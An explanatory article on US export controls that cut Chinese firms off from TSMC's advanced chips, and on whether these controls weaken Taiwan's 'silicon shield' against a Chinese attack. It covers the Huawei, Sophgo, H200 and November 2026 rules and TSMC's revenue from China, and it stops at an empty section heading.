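# US chip export controls and the deterrence of a Chinese attack on Taiwan

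## What the silicon shield is and what the export controls are said to have changed

Taiwan is a self-governing island that the People's Republic of China claims as its territory and has never ruled out taking by force. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced computer chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of those. The silicon shield is the idea that the chips help protect the island because so many countries, including China, would suffer if the factories stopped that Beijing holds back from attacking.

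Since 2020 the United States has progressively barred Chinese firms from the best of these chips through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. Some analysts argue that, as a side effect, China has less to lose if an attack on Taiwan stopped the factories, because it already cannot buy the chips. They add that China may even see an advantage in stopping the factories, since the United States and its allies would lose their supply.

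### What TSMC makes

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Apple and Nvidia, two of its largest customers, design their processors and have TSMC make them. Intel in the United States and Samsung in South Korea also manufacture chips for other companies, but they make their own as well. Pooling orders makes economic sense because the factories, known as fabs, are so expensive. TSMC spent $40.64 billion on equipment and other long-lived assets in the first nine months of 2026, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Few firms could fill plants on that scale with their own products. TSMC had 522 customers in 2024, according to Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, a survey of the industry by Taiwan's representative to Singapore.

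A node is a generation of chipmaking technology. Nodes are named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced ones, but the names no longer measure any particular part of the chip. Each new node packs transistors more densely, which makes chips faster and cuts the power they use. Leading-edge chips are made on the newest nodes, while mature chips, which go into cars, appliances and industrial machinery, are made on older ones, roughly 28 nanometres and above.

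An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which training and running AI models requires. The processing power these chips supply is called compute. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the AI industry, a frontier AI chip such as Nvidia's B200 has three critical inputs. The first is a logic die from a leading-edge node, which is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. The second is high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply. The third is advanced packaging, which joins the die and the memory into one unit. TSMC does this packaging for virtually all high-end AI chips.

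Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI chips, used more than 90% of the world's supply of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its leading-edge logic. The rest of that logic went into phones, personal computers, ordinary servers and other products. A halt at TSMC would therefore cut off far more than AI chips, which affects any estimate of what China stands to lose.

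### How much of the leading edge TSMC holds

TSMC is usually said to make about 90% of the world's most advanced chips. The German broadcaster DW gives a figure of over 90% for the most advanced chips used in AI. Other current figures are much lower, mainly because sources define "advanced" differently. TSMC (2026) counts chips of 7 nanometres and below. The market research firm TrendForce counts 16 nanometres and below, and includes the plants where Intel makes its own processors. Epoch AI counts only 5 nanometres and below, and takes its range from analysts' estimates. The table also uses TrendForce's sales figures, as reported by the news service Focus Taiwan, and forecasts by ITRI, Taiwan's Industrial Technology Research Institute.

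| What the figure counts | TSMC's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Foundry sales at all nodes, April to June 2026 | 72.5% | TrendForce, in Focus Taiwan |
| Capacity of TSMC, Samsung and Intel at 16 nm and better, late 2025 (forecast) | 69% | TrendForce, in Tung |
| World capacity at 5 nm and below, 2024 to 2025 | 85–95% | Epoch AI |
| World capacity at 3 nm, 2029 (forecast) | 69% | ITRI, in Tung |
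| World capacity at 2 nm, 2029 (forecast) | 53% | ITRI, in Tung |

The 5-nanometre cutoff is the useful one for AI, because the current accelerators of all four big designers use dies from the 3- or 5-nanometre families. By that measure, roughly 90% is a fair figure for 2025.

TSMC's lead may not last. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) reports that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in the first quarter of 2026, ahead of TSMC. But launching a product first is far from making it in volume, and TSMC's 2-nanometre process was already bringing in 8% of its wafer revenue by the third quarter. ITRI's forecast for 2029 also assumes that every announced factory opens on schedule. Tung notes that Intel and Samsung have had trouble with yields (the proportion of working chips), costs and finding customers, so TSMC's share could well end up above 53%.

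China has no substitute at this level. ITRI expects China to hold 1% of world capacity at 6 nanometres and below in 2029. For mature chips, TrendForce expects China to have about 53% of world capacity by 2030.

### Why the factories are in Taiwan

The shield depends on geography, and we can learn little about that from a company's market share. According to Tung, more than 90% of TSMC's total capacity and all of its advanced packaging plants were in Taiwan in late 2025. At that point, AI dies made at TSMC's Arizona factory still had to cross the Pacific for TSMC to package them.

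Part of the explanation is technical. TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, told CNBC in January 2026 that bringing up a new node takes very close work between researchers and production staff, and that TSMC sends hundreds of engineers back and forth between its Taiwanese sites to do it. MEXC's *Apa arti kesepakatan AS-Taiwan bagi 'perisai silikon' pulau tersebut* carries his account in Indonesian. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points to the suppliers clustered around the fabs and a deep pool of skilled workers.

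Taiwan's authorities also keep TSMC's overseas fabs at least two generations behind its technology at home, under what the industry calls the N-2 rule. When TSMC announced a further $100 billion of investment in the United States in July 2026, the cabinet promised to work to keep the most advanced technology on the island, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026).

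TSMC has strong reasons to expand outside Taiwan. Washington wants more chips made in the United States, and TSMC now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure* (2026). Taiwan also lacks the land, water and energy to meet demand alone. In January 2026, Taiwan's economics ministry estimated that the island would still have about 85% of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 and close to 80% in 2036. The ministry assumed that TSMC would invest $165 billion in the United States, so both figures may now be somewhat high. Still, 13 of the 20 fabs TSMC was building in October 2026 were in Taiwan, according to Hardwareluxx's *Quartalszahlen bei TSMC* (2026).

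### The two halves of the shield

People use "silicon shield" for two claims. One is that China refrains from attacking Taiwan because it would lose access to the island's chips. The other is that China refrains because the United States and others would defend Taiwan to protect their own chip supply. Taiwan's officials tend to invoke both. In TRT World's *Taiwan plans to keep 'most advanced' chip production on home soil*, deputy foreign minister Francois Chih-chung Wu said he was confident that the United States and Europe would respond to an attack out of national interest, and counted semiconductors among those interests.

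The argument about export controls concerns the half of the silicon shield that depends on China's own losses. Rules that stop Chinese firms from buying chips do not directly change how much Americans need them. The move of factories to Arizona affects the other half, foreign willingness to defend Taiwan, and a reader can judge the strength of that half without taking a view on the controls.

The phrase "silicon shield" dates from around 2000, when the journalist Craig Addison used it in a newspaper article arguing that Taiwan's place in the world's electronics supply protected it from China. It caught on as TSMC pulled ahead of its competitors. During Tsai Ing-wen's presidency (2016 to 2024), Taiwanese spoke of the chip industry as a "divine mountain" guarding the nation. Sceptics say that belief in the shield did harm. *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion 2022),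 a paper for the think tank Defense Priorities, suggests that it contributed to Taiwan's low defence spending.

### Deterrence as a comparison

Deterrence means keeping an opponent from acting by making the expected costs exceed the expected gains. "Expected" brings in probability: a prize that Beijing thinks it has an even chance of winning counts for half its full value. Much simplified, an attack that stops the factories looks worthwhile to Beijing when

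*p* × *G* + *D* > *W* + *a* × *V*

Here *G* is what China would gain by bringing Taiwan under its control, and *p* is the chance that it succeeds. *W* is the total of the costs unrelated to China's own chip supply, such as military losses, sanctions, lost trade and the danger of war with the United States. *V* is what a full supply of TSMC's leading-edge chips is worth to China, and *a* is China's access share, the fraction of the leading-edge chips it wants from TSMC that it can get in peacetime. China can only lose the chips it was getting, so the chip loss is *a* × *V*. *D* is what Beijing thinks it gains when its rivals lose their supply of these chips.

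China's own losses enter this comparison through *a* × *V*. The prospect of foreign intervention enters elsewhere, by raising *W* and lowering *p*.

The formula simplifies how governments decide on war, and it leaves out time. If Beijing expects its chances to worsen, waiting has a disadvantage too. McCallion warns that American efforts to strengthen deterrence could bring an attack forward by convincing Beijing that it is running out of time to act.

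### Four kinds of attack

How long the chips stop, and for whom, depends on what China does.

- In an invasion, Chinese forces land and try to take the island. Production would almost certainly stop during the fighting and would probably not resume under Chinese control, because the fabs need a steady flow of equipment and materials from the United States and its allies. McCallion and CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*, an analysis by the Council on Foreign Relations, both expect that flow to end. Everyone would lose the chips, for years.
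- In a blockade, Chinese ships and aircraft close the island's ports and airspace. The fabs could come through undamaged, but finished chips cannot leave, and production winds down as imported fuel, gases and chemicals run out. The loss lasts as long as the blockade does, plus the time needed to restart.
- In a customs quarantine, the Chinese coast guard stops and inspects ships bound for Taiwan and presents this as law enforcement. Most cargo might still get through. Chips are light and usually travel by air, so exports could continue almost untouched while Beijing tightened or loosened its grip at sea.
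- In a strike on the factories, China uses missiles, sabotage or cyberattacks to put the fabs out of action without trying to take the island. CFR expects that replacing lost Taiwanese capacity would take years. China gains no territory and no chips this way, so damage to its rivals would have to be a large part of the point.

China's chip losses would therefore be serious in an invasion, a blockade or a strike, and close to zero in a mild quarantine. The best-known estimate comes from a study that the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade body, commissioned in 2022. It found that a blockade could cut US economic output by 11% and China's by 16%, according to Finviz, which relays a New York Times report. The study is a poor guide to China's exposure today, because the trade body had an interest in a high estimate and the broadest controls began only that year.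 A 16% fall would also involve losses well beyond AI chips, which is a reason for caution before concluding that a ban on AI chips has removed most of what China had at stake.

### The argument in three steps

1. The controls cut China's access to TSMC's leading-edge chips.
2. With less access, China would lose less if an attack stopped production.
3. The United States and its allies still depend on those chips, so their dependence becomes a target: by stopping production, Beijing could set its rivals back more than itself.

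The first step is a factual question about how far the access share has fallen, and for which chips. The other two are claims about Beijing's incentives, and either can be false while the other is true. In the comparison above, a smaller loss reduces *a* × *V* on the cost side, while the wish to harm rivals, or denial motive, adds *D* to the gains.

If China still relies on TSMC for phone processors and other chips that the rules allow, it has plenty to lose from an attack, and the claim that the controls have reduced its potential losses is weak. Beijing could still decide that halting American progress in AI was worth those losses. If the controls have left China with little to lose, they have removed a restraint but have not necessarily added a motive. Beijing might see no advantage in hurting others because it expected ruinous retaliation, or because it thought factories in Arizona would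 soon make up the shortage.

A third motive, capturing TSMC's factories in order to use them, is often confused with the other two. The three steps do not depend on it and would hold even if everyone agreed that captured factories could never run.

All three steps could be right and still change little if the chips never counted for much in Beijing's thinking. CFR calls China's potential losses a "brake" on hostilities but doubts that they amount to a shield, because Beijing cares more about keeping unification possible than about the economy. CFR expects that China would almost certainly attack if Taiwan formally declared independence, whatever the losses. McCallion reached much the same view in October 2022, two days before the broadest controls came out. This seems right for a full invasion over independence, since the political goal would outweigh everything else. It is less convincing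 for a blockade meant to force concessions from Taipei, because China would have less to gain and the loss of the chips would matter more.

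## How US rules cut Chinese firms off from TSMC, 2020 to 2026

China's access share has fallen in stages. In 2020 the United States cut off a single company, Huawei. In 2022 it barred China from the fastest AI chips, whoever designed them. Since 19 November 2026 TSMC has needed an American licence to ship almost any chip that a Chinese company designs for a node of 16 nanometres or below. Because TSMC makes most of its chips outside the United States, these measures all rely on a part of US law that covers products made abroad with American technology.

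### How Washington can control a Taiwanese chip

American export law covers goods inside the United States, American goods anywhere in the world, and foreign goods in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value (25% for most sales to China). A processor from a TSMC fab usually contains too little American content to count. The foreign direct product rule covers it anyway, because of the tools that TSMC used to make it. For a chip that a Chinese company orders, it works like this:

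1. TSMC's fabs run on American equipment from firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and chip designers work with American software. No foundry can make advanced chips without American technology, according to BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).
2. A chip falls under US law if it is the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which a major component is such a product. One type of American machine on the production line can be enough.
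3. That would take in nearly every advanced chip in the world, so BIS adds a condition about the buyer or the chip. The buyer may be on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. Or the chip may exceed a performance limit and be bound for China.
4. If the chip meets both tests, TSMC must get a licence from BIS before shipping it. BIS publishes the standard by which it judges applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses unless the applicant has a very strong case, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

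BIS can fine a company that ships without a licence and forbid others to supply it with American goods. TSMC's fabs depend on such goods, so losing them would cost it far more than any Chinese order could bring in. In June 2025 Taiwan's government also added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest foundry, to its own list of organisations that Taiwanese firms may supply only with a permit.

### Huawei in 2020

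TSMC used to make the best processors designed by HiSilicon, the chip design arm of the Chinese telecoms equipment and phone maker Huawei. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, which barred American suppliers from selling to it without a licence. TSMC kept making HiSilicon's chips because they had too little American content to fall under the rules of the time.

On 15 May 2020 BIS changed the foreign direct product rule to target Huawei. A foreign foundry now needed a licence to ship Huawei any chip that Huawei or its affiliates had designed, if the foundry used listed American technology to make it. Foundries could still deliver wafers already in production until 14 September.

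Huawei could no longer order chips it had designed, but it could still buy finished processors from another designer, such as Taiwan's MediaTek. BIS closed this gap on 17 August. The licence requirement now covered any chip made with the listed technology, whoever had designed it, if Huawei was the buyer, recipient or end user. BIS also added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List.

TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told investors in July 2020 that the company had taken no new orders from Huawei since 15 May and did not plan to ship to it after 14 September. Huawei had been TSMC's second-largest customer after Apple, accounting for about 14% of its revenue in 2019. Other customers took up the capacity Huawei had used, and TSMC's revenue still rose by about a quarter in 2020.

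Huawei fared much worse. Its consumer chief, Richard Yu, said in August 2020 that the Kirin 9000 would be its last high-end phone processor because nobody could make a successor. Huawei returned to advanced phone chips only in 2023, with a processor made by SMIC. Other Chinese companies kept ordering from TSMC throughout, so the 2020 cut-off ended a large customer's access but had little effect on the rest of China's.

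### AI chips by performance, 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022 BIS moved from controlling a company to controlling a kind of chip. It required a licence to send China any chip above a set performance level, and used the foreign direct product rule to cover chips made in foundries abroad. It also restricted the supply of equipment to Chinese fabs working on advanced nodes, which made it harder for China to make the chips it could no longer buy.

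BIS now measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is twice the number of multiply-and-add steps it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion such steps a second with 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The 2022 control applied to chips that had the equivalent of a TPP of 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more.

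Designers easily got under the limit on transfer rate. Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. The Financial Times reported that Biren, a Shanghai designer and TSMC customer, had cut the published transfer rate of its BR100 from 640 to 576 gigabytes a second.

BIS had learned that chips below the limits could train AI models almost as well as the ones it had banned. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the transfer rate from the test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by die area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needs a licence whatever its size. So does one with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its performance density is at least 5.92, which stops buyers from getting the same computing power out of many small, fast chips. BIS also set a lower band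 of limits for chips that fall a little short of these.

Under the 2023 rule, a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or Macau also needed a licence wherever it took delivery, so a Chinese company could not avoid the requirement by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS added Biren, Moore Threads (another Chinese chip designer) and their subsidiaries to the Entity List, 13 entities in all. Since then, foundries have needed a licence to send them chips, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

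Most other Chinese designers could still use TSMC for chips below the limits, and TSMC largely had to rely on what they said about their designs. But BIS told foundries to treat a package with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors as a warning sign, and a foundry that saw one had to investigate, whatever the customer had claimed.

### Sophgo and the order of November 2024

This system failed within a year or so. In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, Huawei's main AI processor, and found a TSMC die inside, four years after TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes bitcoin-mining machines. TSMC stopped shipping to Sophgo and notified Washington. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

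The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million of these dies and that Huawei had them all. The figure came from government officials. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more.

BIS did not name Sophgo in its 2025 rule, but it explained why a foundry can miss this kind of diversion. Contracts may forbid a foundry to study the customer's design file, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from the file anyway. If another firm does the packaging, the foundry may never see the finished product. A customer could order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have a packaging firm build it into something much more powerful. BIS had also found that some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceeded the performance limit, so foundries had no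 warning sign for them.

BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company by writing to it, without publishing a rule, and it did this with TSMC in early November 2024. According to Reuters, the letter covered AI accelerators and graphics processors made for Chinese customers at 7 nanometres or below, and TSMC was to stop shipping them from 11 November. TSMC could still ship phone processors. In January 2025 BIS added 16 more companies, including Sophgo, to the Entity List, 14 under China and two under Singapore.

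### The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025

The letter bound only TSMC. In January 2025 BIS published a rule for all foundries and packaging firms. A foundry must now presume that any logic chip on a 16- or 14-nanometre node or below is a data-centre AI chip that needs a licence, unless it can show otherwise. BIS chose the node as the trigger because a foundry always knows which node it is using but may have only the customer's word for the chip's performance.

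The rule gave foundries three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer is one that BIS has approved, or it counts as "authorised". The approved list began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Authorised designers are companies from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries that agree to let the foundry report on them to BIS.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and Macau, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
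- A packaging firm on a second BIS list does the packaging and attests to the same thing. TSMC, Samsung, Intel and the Taiwanese packager ASE are on this list.

For packages without high-bandwidth memory, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry estimates the count by multiplying the number of transistors the node can fit in a square millimetre by the area of the die. On a node that fits 100 million per square millimetre, a die reaches 30 billion transistors at 300 square millimetres.

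BIS keeps Chinese designers off the approved list by excluding companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, on the grounds that they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. These designers were not eligible for authorised status either. They could therefore use TSMC's advanced nodes without a licence only by qualifying on transistor count, and only if TSMC or another firm that BIS trusted packaged their chips.

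The transistor count worked well for phone chips. Xiaomi says its XRING O1, a 3-nanometre phone processor, has 19 billion transistors, far below the limit of 30 billion. A top-end AI processor would far exceed it. But Chinese companies could still have TSMC make smaller AI chips that stayed under both the transistor and the performance limits.

The rule took effect days before the change of US president and was not repealed. It is less clear how strictly BIS applied it. *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* (Tom's Hardware) reports that a member of the House called on the government to enforce a Biden-era duty on chipmakers to vet their customers. In April 2026, BIS extended the deadline for designers to apply for approved status from 13 April to 31 December (BIS rule, 2026). This gave companies outside China more time but changed nothing for Chinese ones.

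### Nvidia's H200 and Chinese firms abroad

The Trump administration tightened and then loosened the controls on AI chips from American designers. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to fit the 2023 limits. By August it was letting sales resume in return for 15% of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip.

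BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips going to users in China and Macau. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and it must already have been on sale in the United States. The H200 qualifies easily, and AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of 20,919, qualifies narrowly. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, is far over the TPP limit.

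The exporter has to meet several other conditions:

- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to customers in the United States. If American buyers have taken 400,000 of a chip, China can have at most 200,000.
- Sales to China must not delay any American order, and they must not use foundry capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
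- The Chinese recipient must vet its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must test a sample from each shipment there.

Only exports from the United States qualify. TSMC makes the H200's logic die in Taiwan, so the chip has to go through the United States before Nvidia can sell it to China under the policy. The presumption of denial still applies to shipments from any other country. The condition on foundry capacity also gives American buyers priority over Chinese ones at TSMC.

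The January rule raised China's access share on paper by opening a legal way to buy an AI chip with more than three times the TPP at which a licence is required. It did not help Chinese designers who wanted TSMC to make their chips. BIS could also refuse any application, and it expected the rule to bring only about 100 more applications a year.

BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' branches abroad, so a Chinese firm had a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Singapore. There was also some doubt about whether these branches needed a licence at all. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system, had partly restated the older controls on Chinese-owned firms, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a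 briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that this left companies unsure which of the older requirements still applied.

On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), Chinese firms may have been able to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences for 18 months before that. Trump administration officials disputed that there had ever been a gap. The text of the 2023 rule gives their position some support, but a requirement that sellers believed had lapsed would not have stopped many sales.

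### The rule of 19 November 2026

The rule now in force, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", has affected TSMC through its part on foundries. BIS (2026) did not mention foundries when it announced the rule, and presented it as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by using data centres in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three routes by which a Chinese company could still get advanced computing power, all of which the rule restricts: renting it abroad, having chips diverted through a third country, and designing chips for a foreign foundry to make.

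The control on renting now requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, equivalent to about 758 H200s or 334 B200s. Several linked data centres count as one. The control covers only data centres outside the United States, and it exempts computing used purely for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products or videos. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

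BIS says its 2023 rule has always covered some cases in which Chinese companies rent computing power, including those where a company uses more than half of a data centre's total. It has invited companies that thought otherwise to report themselves, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

To prevent diversion, the rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company.

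National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the changes for foundries. If a chip's designer is in China, or has its ultimate parent there, neither the foundry nor an approved packaging firm can any longer overcome the presumption by counting transistors. The designer itself has to be approved or authorised, which no Chinese company can be. A separate provision requires a licence for covered chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorised, wherever in the world the foundry sends them. The foreign direct product rule also remains in place.

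| Chip from TSMC | Before 19 November 2026 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Any chip for Huawei | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese-designed AI chip above the performance limits | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Chinese-designed chip at 16 nm or below, under 30 billion transistors and the performance limits | No licence if TSMC or an approved packager attested to the count | Licence needed |
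| Qualcomm or MediaTek phone processor for a Chinese phone maker | No licence | No licence |
| Nvidia H200 for a user in China | Licence needed, case-by-case review | Licence needed, case-by-case review |

The third row shows the change. Until November, a Chinese designer could use TSMC's most advanced nodes if its chip was not too powerful. Now the rules depend on who designed the chip, so a phone processor faces the same presumption as an AI accelerator.

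Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes the change as "narrowing" the ways to overcome the presumption, while National Law Review describes it as removing two of them. *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that BIS's introduction to the rule is clear that Chinese designers lose the ability to overcome the presumption. The passage of the regulation it quotes still refers to "transistor-count criteria", which might seem to leave an exception for small chips, but TSMC has acted on the reading in BIS's introduction.

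### What TSMC has stopped making

TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*, The Straits Times, 2026). Affected Chinese designers can generally still use the 28- and 40-nanometre processes, a large step down for an AI chip, as long as their chips do not use high-bandwidth memory or need advanced packaging.

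TSMC is also looking more closely at where customers operate, who their parent companies and major shareholders are, who packages their chips and how the chips are shipped. The checks extend to orders placed through subsidiaries or intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe, Japan and South-east Asia. Tighter checks are an obvious step after the Sophgo case, since a ban based on the designer's nationality gives designers a reason to hide it. In public, TSMC has said only that it will comply with the new rules as applicable and that it does not comment on market rumours.

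A separate source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. If the source is right, the November 2024 letter and the January 2025 rule blocked less than their wording suggests, and the latest rule may have cut China off from some AI chips as well as phone chips.

The Financial Times reported on 19 November that TSMC and Samsung had told Chinese customers they were also pausing some deliveries already due while they applied for licences. The paused deliveries include smartphone chips, according to Asianet Newsable's account of the report, *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. One industry insider expected Washington to approve licences for phone chips but thought the process could significantly delay manufacturing.

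Most Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo phones are probably unaffected because they run on processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek, which are both approved designers, as Kiến Thức's *TSMC siết đơn chip Trung Quốc, Xiaomi và OPPO bị ảnh hưởng?* (in Vietnamese) points out. The chips at risk are the ones that Chinese phone makers design themselves, mainly Xiaomi's XRING.

The rule affects more than phone chips. The 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are about a decade old, and *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) lists chips for televisions and cars among those under threat. A source told Nikkei Asia that the rule also affects processors for autonomous driving. Nikkei reported that TSMC had also paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it checked them. Holland & Knight singles out Israel, whose designers cannot be authorised and so need approved status or a licence straight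 away.

Some of this disruption will be temporary. The rule gives certain shipments already on their way 30 days to arrive, and designers outside China can apply for approval. It is an "interim final rule", so it already binds companies while BIS takes comments until 19 January 2027. For Chinese designers, the most important thing is how BIS handles the phone-chip licences. If it grants them quickly, companies like Xiaomi will get their supply back, although they will then need US permission for chips that, until November, TSMC could make for them without it.

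## What China still gets from TSMC

TSMC's chips still reach China in large numbers. Chinese companies order some directly, as Xiaomi did until November. Apple and Qualcomm processors arrive inside phones. Nvidia can apply to sell certain AI chips there, smugglers bring in others, and Chinese AI companies rent computing power in data centres abroad. China also buys mature chips, which the controls barely restrict. The controls have severely cut China's access to AI chips but have had much less effect on the rest of what it gets from TSMC.

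### TSMC's revenue from Chinese customers

TSMC reports every quarter how much of its revenue comes from customers based in China. Its *Operating Results Review* for the end of 2025 gives the figures for 2024 and 2025, and earlier editions give those for earlier years. The full-year dollar amounts are China's share for each year multiplied by TSMC's total revenue. For the second quarter of 2026, Dolphin Research, which writes commentary for investors, put revenue from mainland China at about $2.4 billion of TSMC's $40.2 billion total.

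| Period | Share from customers based in China | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 20% | $6.9 billion |
| 2020 | 17% | $7.7 billion |
| 2021 | 10% | $5.7 billion |
| 2022 | 11% | $8.3 billion |
| 2023 | 12% | $8.3 billion |
| 2024 | 11% | $9.9 billion |
| 2025 | 9% | $11.0 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 6% | $2.4 billion (one quarter) |

TSMC's revenue from Chinese customers rose by more than half between 2019 and 2025, even though their share of its total revenue more than halved. Revenue from China fell sharply only in 2021, the first full year without Huawei, and then recovered as other Chinese customers ordered more. China's share kept falling mainly because American companies were buying so many AI chips. TSMC's revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew by 48% in 2025 alone. Revenue from China in the 2026 quarter was a little below the 2025 quarterly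 average of about $2.75 billion, and that quarter came before the November rule.

These figures are a poor measure of what China gets, because TSMC sorts revenue by where the customer is based. The processor in an iPhone sold in Shanghai counts as North American revenue, as does an Nvidia chip that ends up in a Chinese data centre. A MediaTek phone chip counts under Asia Pacific. But some of the chips that Chinese companies order leave China again inside exported goods.

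The figures also combine leading-edge and mature chips, and TSMC does not publish a breakdown by node for each region. Chips at 28 nanometres and above brought in 19% of its wafer revenue in 2025, about twice China's share of total revenue. So on these figures alone, mature chips could have made up all of what Chinese customers bought, or almost none of it.

TSMC makes some of its chips in mainland China. Its Nanjing and Shanghai fabs, which mainly make 16- and 28-nanometre chips, earned a net profit of about NT$39.2 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce's *TSMC's 2025 Overseas Split* (2026). That was about 2% of TSMC's profit. Fighting over Taiwan might not damage those two plants, but they would struggle to keep running for long without TSMC's engineers and foreign suppliers.

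### Chips designed in China

Xiaomi's XRING phone processor is the best-known chip a Chinese company has designed for TSMC's advanced nodes. Chinese companies also designed chips for cars' driver-assistance systems, which need a lot of computing power. Horizon Robotics, a Beijing company that supplies many Chinese carmakers, had TSMC make its Journey 5 driving chip at 16 nanometres.

Chinese customers paid TSMC about $11 billion in 2025. TSMC gets about 80% of its total wafer revenue from nodes of 20 nanometres or below, but the share is probably lower for Chinese customers because export controls stop TSMC from making the most expensive AI chips for them. If between a third and two thirds of their spending went on these newer nodes, TSMC received roughly $4 billion to $7 billion for making Chinese-designed chips on them.

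The November rule narrows this route more than any other, since all of these chips now need a licence. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026), relaying the Financial Times report on the paused deliveries, notes that the foundries have not stopped supplying China altogether and that the list of affected customers does not show which chips are held up. It names Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as Chinese customers of Samsung. Some Chinese-designed AI chips therefore never depended on Taiwan for manufacturing, and an attack on the island would not directly stop their production.

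### Foreign processors in Chinese devices

The largest remaining flow of leading-edge chips into China is processors designed by foreign companies. About 285 million smartphones were sold in China in 2025. Huawei sold roughly one in six of them, with processors made by SMIC. Most of the others used chips from Qualcomm, MediaTek or Apple, and TSMC makes nearly all of those companies' better chips. Cheaper phones often use chips from Unisoc, a Shanghai designer that has also relied on TSMC.

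Apple made about $64 billion of sales in Greater China (which includes Hong Kong and Taiwan) in its 2025 financial year, about 15% of its total. Apple accounted for about 17% of TSMC's revenue that year, or $21 billion. If Apple's spending on TSMC chips is split across regions in proportion to its sales, TSMC earned about $3 billion from chips in Apple products bought in Greater China. Qualcomm depends more on China, as 46% of its revenue in its 2024 financial year came from customers headquartered there.

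The November rule does not affect this route, because Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek are all approved designers. A Chinese phone maker that was developing its own processor therefore now has a reason to go back to buying one from an American or Taiwanese company, and TSMC would still make the chip.

Many of these processors leave China again, because factories there still assemble most of the world's iPhones and export the majority. If TSMC stopped production, China would lose the assembly work and export earnings from those phones, but Chinese users would lose only the phones sold in China.

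### Mature chips and the trade figures

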